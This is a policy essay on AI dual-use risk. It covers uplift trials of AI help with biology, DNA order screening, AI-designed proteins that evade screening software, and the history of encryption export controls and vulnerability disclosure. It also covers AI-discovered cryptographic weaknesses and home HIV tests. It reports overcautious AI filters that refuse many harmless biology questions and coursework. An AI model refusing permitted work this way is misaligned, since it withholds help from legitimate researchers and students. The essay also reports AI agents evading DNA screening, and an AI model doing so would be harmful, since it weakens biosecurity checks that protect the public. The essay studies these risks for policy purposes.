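AI made no significant difference to the main result, and almost everyone in both groups failed, but it seemed to help people get further before they failed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

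AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across several biology tests. On one set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts had averaged 22% on the parts they took, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices were therefore getting much less out of the models than they could have.

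Planning an attack goes beyond answering test questions. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used its new Beam model before release, and ten used Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median score of zero for both groups. Only one person with Beam and two with Kimi K3 scored above zero. The test measured marginal risk by comparing the two models, so it cannot show how much either adds to an internet search. With so few participants, it could also easily have missed a real difference between them.

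### What a small effect in 2025 says about later models

Completion rates in Active Site's trial were so low that it could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The results make a tenfold improvement with the models of 2025 very unlikely, but a moderate improvement remains possible.

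In a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) also question the common explanation that participants failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. In one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work had stopped the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 21% that the earlier count implied.

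Many of the others had followed bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, but this finding does not show how much better a novice would do today. The 29 who chose correctly may have been the most careful people in the group, in which case better advice would help the others less. Only another laboratory trial can measure the improvement, and Reflection has begun some for more capable models.

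Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A lone attacker would have to arrange everything and make each step work with the next.

Trials with novices are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to use the equipment. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company did not think the model had reached its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed the equivalent decision for Mythos 5.1 and urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and let outsiders assess the risk independently.

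Before the trial, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had argued for a stronger conclusion, that models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon. The paper relied on the guidance models gave, whereas Active Site tested whether beginners could act on such guidance. The two kinds of evidence may agree more as models' advice improves. Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own.

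Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the danger to the public by the same amount. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That increase is still serious, because a single outbreak could kill a very large number of people.

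### Filters, vetted scientists and missing data

The companies have acted without waiting for another trial. Anthropic's filters for its Fable models block a wide range of biology questions. According to IntuitionLabs, when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

SecureBio, a non-profit, tests such filters with 542 questions written by specialists. It sorts them by who should get an answer: only people with special permission for the most dangerous topics, verified researchers for the next group, and everyone for harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless questions in October and 57% in early November. The model probably answers a larger share of everyday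 questions, since SecureBio chose some of the harmless ones for their resemblance to dangerous ones. But researchers whose work resembles dangerous research, such as vaccine developers, are among the people society most needs in an outbreak.

Users noticed the effect as soon as Fable 5 came out. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions sometimes comically broad. An anonymous biologist writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* complained that the filters blocked undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health. These are individual complaints, and counting refusals does not measure how much research the filters have delayed or prevented.

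There is some evidence that monitoring catches real cases. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. One had asked for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. The company admitted that it could not always distinguish weapons work from vaccine research. It blocked the accounts without being certain, so it may have banned some legitimate researchers. Any who were working on weapons still have their training and laboratories, and can switch to an open-weight model.

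Vetted access is meant to reduce the burden on honest researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all check users who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026). These checks may be easier in biology than in cybersecurity, where many skilled people work alone. Most biologists who handle dangerous organisms work for an institution with a safety officer who can confirm what they are doing. But checking credentials could still approve a malicious scientist at a military institute and turn away an honest student or small clinic that has none.

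Removing hazardous material from the training data matters most for open-weight models, because companies cannot vet their users. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Such models can be very capable in a narrow field. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria and could become treatments for infections. It also notes that a fairly small model can do such work after further training on detailed genetic data. A skilled user could therefore restore some of what the developers removed, although this takes more expertise than switching off a filter.

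### Checking orders for DNA

An attacker still has to obtain physical material, however good a model's advice is. Researchers often order DNA from companies that make it to their specification. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

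Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls this an honour system in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win their business. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

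On November 5 the White House issued a policy that partly addresses the problem. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

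| Buyers | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| American researchers with federal funding | Must use certified suppliers; the rules take full effect in October 2027 |
| Other American buyers | No federal requirement; bills in both houses of Congress would cover them |
| Buyers in Britain | Guidance only; ministers are considering a law |

The Straits Times reports the British position in *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, and the European Union and New Zealand have begun similar efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could also spread through trade, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. But about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen orders.

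American specialists welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but identified gaps, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that buyers could split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not cover DNA-printing machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part.

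Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, an order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught. A supplier that only refuses the order leaves the buyer free to try elsewhere, so reporting matters as much as refusal. Under the new American policy, flagged orders go to authorities such as the FBI, which makes every attempt risky for the buyer.

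### Screening software against AI-designed proteins

Screening works by recognising similarities to known threats. AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks quite different, though the protein may still work in the same way. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer. Suppliers' screening software failed to recognise many of them.

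The researchers then worked with the suppliers to repair the software, which greatly improved detection. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the repaired software still missed a small fraction of the variants. Nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

This part of biological defence is software, so suppliers could install the repair about as easily as any other update. The next repair may be harder, because software cannot find artificial proteins that do not exist yet by comparing them with a list. One expert who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre saw predicting the dangers of such proteins as a significant future challenge.

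Publishing the full results would have helped other researchers improve the software, but it could also have helped people evade it. The researchers published the general findings and gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a non-profit that works on biological security. IBBIS releases them in tiers, with stricter checks on the requester's identity and purpose for more hazardous material. Other scientists can still verify the work, but they have to wait for approval, and someone has to fund the reviews for as long as the data remain dangerous.

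### Defences that do not depend on knowing the virus

Screening cannot stop an attacker who gets the material some other way, and it does nothing about natural outbreaks. Other defences act after a virus has begun to spread, and a hypothetical example shows why their speed matters so much. It starts with 100 infected people and assumes that infections double at a steady rate until a vaccine is widely available.

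| How quickly infections double | Infections if the vaccine takes 100 days | Infections if it takes 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days | About 100,000 | About 100 million |
| Every 20 days | About 3,000 | About 100,000 |

A real outbreak would not grow so steadily, because people change their behaviour and survivors become immune. But in the table, slowing the spread by half protects as many people as having the vaccine 100 days sooner. Early detection also helps, since every ten days' warning can halve the number of infections that doctors eventually face. For example, laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage before hospitals notice a pattern among their patients.

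Masks and cleaner indoor air can slow the spread of a virus before anyone has identified it. Governments can store reusable respirators for years, and building owners can improve ventilation or install filters and ultraviolet lamps that inactivate germs. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others. If masks and cleaner air each prevented 30% of infections, the average would fall to 2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.98, and the outbreak would slowly shrink. These measures protect against airborne diseases but do little against one that spreads through food or insects. They also have to be in place before an outbreak, because a country cannot refit its schools and hospitals in a few weeks.

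AI could shorten the search for a vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, wants to be able to produce one within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Design takes up only part of that time, and a better model would not shorten the wait for trial volunteers' immune systems to respond. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to develop medicines and vaccines and to prevent the misuse of AI. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more.

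Gronvall would like to see more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

### Whether controlling materials is enough

Limits on AI models may seem unnecessary if attackers cannot get the biological materials they need. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers one of the few points where digital designs must become physical. Supplier screening works the same way whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight one without refusals. The burden falls mainly on suppliers and a few of their customers, while a model's filter can affect anyone who asks a question about biology. ChinaTalk favours screening as one measure among several, but the same facts could support removing most filters once screening is universal.

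Gronvall objects that people can alter organisms in many ways without ordering DNA. Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, likewise wants the screening of DNA orders to be one of several safeguards, along with managed access to sensitive tools. Screening also works best against buyers who have no good reason to place an order, and the scientists whom Anthropic blocked might have had a good reason.

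The two kinds of barrier also depend on each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on several tested tasks, including evading DNA screening. Suppose 100 people try to buy dangerous material and suppliers catch 90 of them. If help from an unrestricted model reduced that to 70, 30 people would succeed instead of 10. A filter that blocks such help therefore strengthens the physical barrier, even if it stops nobody from learning biology.

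This argument supports narrow filters, not blocking coursework. By Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, a restriction is easier to justify when later measures are inadequate. They are inadequate for now because the American rules do not take full effect until October 2027 and do not cover private buyers, and vaccines still take months. As screening improves, companies could allow more questions about ordinary biology while keeping their limits on the few topics that would help someone get past the remaining checks.

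## Lessons from encryption controls and vulnerability disclosure

A DNA supplier can check an order because it has to make and ship a physical product, whereas software can cross a border without being shipped. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption software, while security researchers argued over whether to publish unfixed flaws. Both disputes returned in December 2026, after researchers testing new AI models found weaknesses in encryption itself.

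### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In an ordinary cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could get quick approval to export some products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States have about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

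The government had serious reasons for the controls. The National Security Agency (NSA) needed to be able to read the foreign communications it intercepted. The FBI feared that encryption would make court-approved wiretaps useless. Its director, Louis Freeh, told Congress about Ramzi Yousef, who had plotted to blow up American airliners and kept encrypted files on a laptop. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee accepted that the controls had helped to delay the spread of strong encryption. But many companies preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere, so the controls also left Americans with weaker protection. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually.

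In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally take out of the country. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

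The government also tried a compromise, the Clipper chip, which it announced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption for phone calls, but two federal agencies would each hold part of the key needed to decrypt them. Critics objected that anyone who stole or abused those key parts could listen too. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access, and few people bought the chip.

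By the end of the 1990s the export controls were less effective and more costly to business. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American firms complained of lost sales, and online shops needed secure payments. An appeals court panel also ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries, after a technical review.

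### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The weak ciphers stayed in existing software after the rules were relaxed. Developers had built browsers and web servers to support both the strong American versions and the weak export ones, and many servers still accepted the weak ones 15 years later.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could alter its opening messages so that the website offered a 512-bit RSA export key. (RSA keys have to be much longer than those of an ordinary cipher to give the same protection.) Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for one. The attacker could break it within hours on rented computers, for about $100, and then read or change traffic between the user and the site. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates still supported export keys.

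Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a similar attack on another method of agreeing keys. The attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Many servers used the same published number in their calculations, so an attacker could spend a week preparing for that number and then break each connection in about a minute.

The NSA wanted weak encryption abroad so that it could read foreign messages. But anyone who found the weakness could use it, and by 2015 it endangered Americans as well.

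PGP is a close parallel to an open-weight model, because people can keep their copies of either after the law changes. It is not a close parallel to a hosted model, because users have no copy to keep. Foreign substitutes may also take longer to appear for AI than they did for PGP, since training a leading model takes a data centre, whereas a few programmers could write an encryption program.

The larger difference is that strong encryption mostly protects its user and harms others by hiding what a criminal is doing, while an AI model that writes exploits can break into someone else's computer. The failure of export controls is therefore good evidence against weakening tools that protect people, but weaker evidence against restricting tools that can be used to attack them. The controls also partly worked, giving American intelligence some extra years of readable messages.

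### From secrecy to deadlines

In 1988 a worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found a software flaw could report it to CERT/CC, which would tell the software's maker privately. It usually published nothing until a patch was ready. Researchers complained that some makers left flaws unrepaired for years because customers did not know about them.

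Some researchers began to practise full disclosure, publishing all the details of a flaw at once, often with a working exploit. Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, became their main outlet. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaw, that customers had a right to protect themselves, and that embarrassment would make vendors act. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called this "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay and argued that published exploits had helped people write destructive worms.

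Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately, then publishes the flaw after a set time, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day limit in 2014. Both allow exceptions, and Project Zero gives a vendor only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

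### How long a vendor should have

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the disclosure deadline as a way to influence the vendor. The vendor pays for the patch, and a quick patch costs more than a slow one, but customers suffer most of the damage from attacks. Without outside pressure, the vendor will therefore usually take longer than is best overall.

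An invented example with this structure shows why the best disclosure deadline is neither very short nor very long. A patch that takes t weeks costs the vendor 100/t. While the flaw is secret, users lose 1 a week, because a few attackers may find it independently. Once the flaw is public and unpatched, users lose 16 a week. The vendor counts only a quarter of users' losses, through damage to its sales and reputation.

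With no deadline, the vendor minimises 100/t + t/4 and takes 20 weeks. If the flaw is already public, the vendor minimises 100/t + 4t and takes five weeks. If the deadline is between five and 20 weeks, the vendor gains by waiting until the deadline but loses by missing it, so it delivers on the deadline day.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Vendor's cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
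| Immediate publication | Week 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 weeks | Week 5 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 5 weeks | Week 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 weeks | Week 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 weeks, or none | Week 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

A two-week deadline is too short for this vendor, which would still take five weeks to release the patch, leaving attackers three weeks to exploit the published flaw. A 20-week deadline has no effect, because the vendor would have taken 20 weeks without one.

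Arora, Telang and Xu also examine two complications. The first is that extra time does not always produce a better patch. The second is that some users may be able to protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature. In that case the best disclosure deadline is shorter, but users who can't protect themselves may be worse off. A hospital that needs the feature, for example, would face attackers who had learned of the flaw earlier because the deadline was shortened to help other users.

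### What happened to patches and attacks

The evidence suggests that publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Firm deadlines also seem to help. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though other pressures on vendors also grew in that period.

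Publishing a software flaw helps attackers too. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not kept users safe. But after publication, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more targets, but did not change their total number. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because defenders were busy. AI projects now find flaws by the hundred, so disclosing them all in full could have an especially large effect.

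A patch can reveal as much about a flaw as a public announcement. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks. Attackers evidently learned about the flaw from the patch and targeted people who had not installed it.

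### When someone else finds the same flaw

Delaying disclosure of a flaw protects users only if few other people find it in the meantime. Estimates made before capable AI differ on how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits and calculated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws, many in heavily studied products such as Chrome and Android, and put the figure at 15% to 20%.

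If other people rediscover 20% of flaws within a year, they would rediscover about 5% within a 90-day disclosure deadline. AI could raise that rate considerably, since anyone can run the same model on the same code. If the rate rose to 20% a month, other people would rediscover 49% of flaws before the deadline. Nobody has published a reliable current rate, but someone tried to exploit the PHP flaws four days before they were disclosed.

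Coordinated disclosure also assumes that most users can install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals. That assumption is doubtful now that an open-weight model can turn a Firefox patch into an attack within two days.

In the invented example, suppose AI makes rediscovery four times as common, so users lose 4 a week while the flaw is secret. The best deadline falls from ten weeks to five, and the total cost doubles to 40. If AI also cuts the cost of making a patch to a quarter, the best deadline falls to two and a half weeks and the total returns to 20. So shorter deadlines make sense where AI has sped up repairs, but elsewhere they only limit the damage.

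### Three findings about cryptography

In the second half of 2026, AI companies faced these choices three times over cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. Their disclosures differed according to how many people relied on the system and how practical the attack was.

| Finding | What depended on the system | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attack on HAWK, July | HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard | The weakness itself |
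| Anthropic's attack on lattice problems, November | Two new standards, though the attack was impractical | Full papers, after outside experts had seen drafts |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's undisclosed findings, December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The existence of weaknesses, but no methods |

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Publishing the finding was easy to justify because it stopped a weak design from becoming a standard.

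The November papers concerned lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryptographers designed these new "post-quantum" standards to resist the quantum computers that may one day break older methods. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a group of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes people use, Anthropic's attack would need far more computing than the best previous attacks, which were already impractical.

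Even a few weeks of secrecy caused trouble. According to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, someone briefed on the lattice work posted the main paper's title in scrambled form, and others unscrambled it the next morning. Rumours had already spread that AI had broken encryption. One critic blamed Anthropic's secrecy for the panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes commentators had waited for the papers.

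The undisclosed findings are more serious. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. American agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

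The warning itself could help attackers, because the NSA told organisations which algorithms to look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Computers use these curves to agree on keys and to sign certificates, which show that a website is genuine. An attacker could draw the same inference and concentrate on those curves. But a vaguer warning would have left defenders unsure what to replace.

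Many defenders have to guess at part of the threat. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the vendor gets the full details so that it can write a patch, but Mozilla was not told what the discoveries were. Its *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used cryptographic system, which would endanger a few valuable targets first. Mozilla could act on that assumption because replacements already existed. If a vulnerable system had no replacement, withholding details of the weakness would hinder the people who had to design one.

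### The request for a pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Head Topics describes a request to limit the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing their progress with the government since the summer. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials worried that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

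In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

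The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, for the view that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". They added that laboratories outside America also do research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If friendly researchers stop trying, users will learn which systems are weak only when an attacker exploits them.

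The history of encryption gives some support to each side. In the 1970s IBM designed DES, a cipher that became an American standard. By 1974 its designers had discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers. They strengthened DES against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. Outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. But in 1977 three researchers at MIT independently invented a new kind of encryption, now called RSA, only four years after the British mathematician Clifford Cocks had secretly invented it for an intelligence agency.

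With AI, the shorter interval before rediscovery is probably the better guide, because two companies have already found weaknesses separately within months and others are building similar models. Theft is also a concern, since IBM's secret was on paper in one organisation, while an AI company's findings may be on computers that foreign spies are trying to enter. AI therefore strengthens both Goldwasser's concern about rediscovery and the NSA's concern about theft.

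The two positions differ less over searching for weaknesses than over what to do after finding one. Evidence that a widely used curve is weak helps defenders, because they can stop using the curve. Further work to make the attack easier helps a thief more, though it also helps defenders judge how urgently to act. A small, well-protected team could do the first kind of research and much less of the second. The 21 cryptographers want the companies to keep sharing what they tried and which systems resisted, which a complete halt would end.

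The NSA protects American secrets and reads foreign ones, so an unpublished attack is both a danger and an opportunity for it. In the 1990s it wanted other people's encryption to be weak, but now it is urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption, so the comparison with export controls holds only in part. Both cases involve a request to hold back research and doubt about whether foreign researchers would do the same.

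### Replacing the locks

A software patch usually repairs one program, but replacing an encryption method requires the computers at both ends of a connection to support the new one. Firefox has offered post-quantum encryption since October 2024, but only 52% of its secure connections use it, mainly because many web servers don't support it. Certificates are further behind. Mozilla says no publicly trusted organisation issues post-quantum certificates yet, and a little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a key based on P-256, one of the curves under suspicion, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

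Website owners can meanwhile switch to larger elliptic curves or long RSA keys. Valsorda considers these only a stopgap, since attacks tend to improve. For the encryption itself, he recommends a hybrid of an older method and ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. Hybrids also give some protection if a later discovery weakens lattice-based methods such as ML-KEM.

OpenAI and Anthropic intend to move their own systems to new cryptography by the first half of 2027. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace the encryption on their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to replace the signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. If outsiders took 16 years to rediscover the withheld attack, as they did with DES, all of this would be finished in time. If they took four years, as they did with RSA, the most important federal systems would have new encryption just in time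 but might still be using the old signatures.

The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. A patch stops further attacks on a program, but new encryption cannot protect a diplomatic cable or medical record that a foreign agency copied in 2026, even if the migration finishes on time. This is a strong reason both to withhold the method for longer than 90 days and to hurry the migration, because each month that the old encryption stays in use adds to what the agency can eventually read.

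But secrecy without a publication date removes the pressure that made coordinated disclosure work. Like the vendor in the invented example, an organisation may postpone an expensive repair if others will suffer most of the losses. Google is applying pressure in another way. After March 15, its Chrome browser will show a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site whose certificate relies on P-256. This gives website owners a deadline they cannot easily ignore, without telling attackers how to break anything.

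## Lessons from public-health tools

In 2026, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research because American officials worried that China might steal the work. Health authorities have more often restricted a tool because they worried about what ordinary people would do with it. Some of those decisions are decades old, so researchers have had time to measure the results.

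### Home HIV tests

Laboratories began testing blood for HIV in 1985. In late 1987, the businessman Elliott Millenson's company applied to sell a test that people could use at home, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to consider the application. The FDA did not approve a test that people could read for themselves until July 2012. In *The quiet scandal of the HIV home test kit*, Parloff (2012) blames this delay for many avoidable infections.

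The officials' fears were understandable in 1988, when doctors could do little for infected people who did not yet feel ill. Fischer, Abrahams and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of HIV self-testing and the introduction of digital interventions*, report that activists at the first public hearing handed out the obituary of a San Francisco man who had killed himself in 1985 after learning that he had the virus. Cowan (2006), in *Summary of 11/3/05 BPAC Session*, lists other risks the FDA considered. Someone might trust a negative result too soon after exposure, or force another person to take a test, and health workers would find it harder to trace an infected person's partners.

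The FDA changed its position in stages.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Refuses to consider home tests |
| 1989 | Limits blood-collection kits to professional use, with no results sent directly to the person tested |
| 1990 | Its advisers recommend against a kit for collecting blood at home, because of too little data |
| 1995 | Says it may approve home collection if a laboratory does the test and a trained person gives the result |
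| 1996 | Approves the first such kit |
| 2005 | Begins to consider tests that people read themselves |
| 2012 | Approves the first of these |

Even the new policy in the FDA's *Home Specimen Collection Kit Systems Intended for Human Immunodeficiency Virus* (1995) did not cover tests that people read themselves. When the FDA (1996) approved the first collection kit, it cited more accurate tests, treatments for people without symptoms, and the benefit to public health if more people knew they had HIV.

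*Use of a home-use test to diagnose HIV infection* reports that people bought 174,316 collection kits in the first year. About 0.9% of users tested positive, and 49% of those, or roughly 770 people, had never been tested before and might otherwise not have known they had HIV. Fischer and colleagues found no reports of suicide linked to those tests. But users who tested positive got their results from a counsellor by phone, so the first-year data don't show what would happen when people read a result alone.

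In May 2012 the FDA's advisers considered the risk of false results from a self-read HIV test and voted unanimously that its benefits outweighed its possible risks, according to the blood-bank association AABB (2012). The FDA (2012) expected the test to detect 92% of infections and to give one false positive for every 5,000 uninfected users. If 10,000 people took it and 100 of them had HIV, it would detect 92 infections, miss eight and give about two false positives. The harm from those eight misses depends on what the users would have done without the test. Those who would have gone to a clinic for a better test are worse off, while those who would not have been tested lose little, unless a false negative makes them careless.

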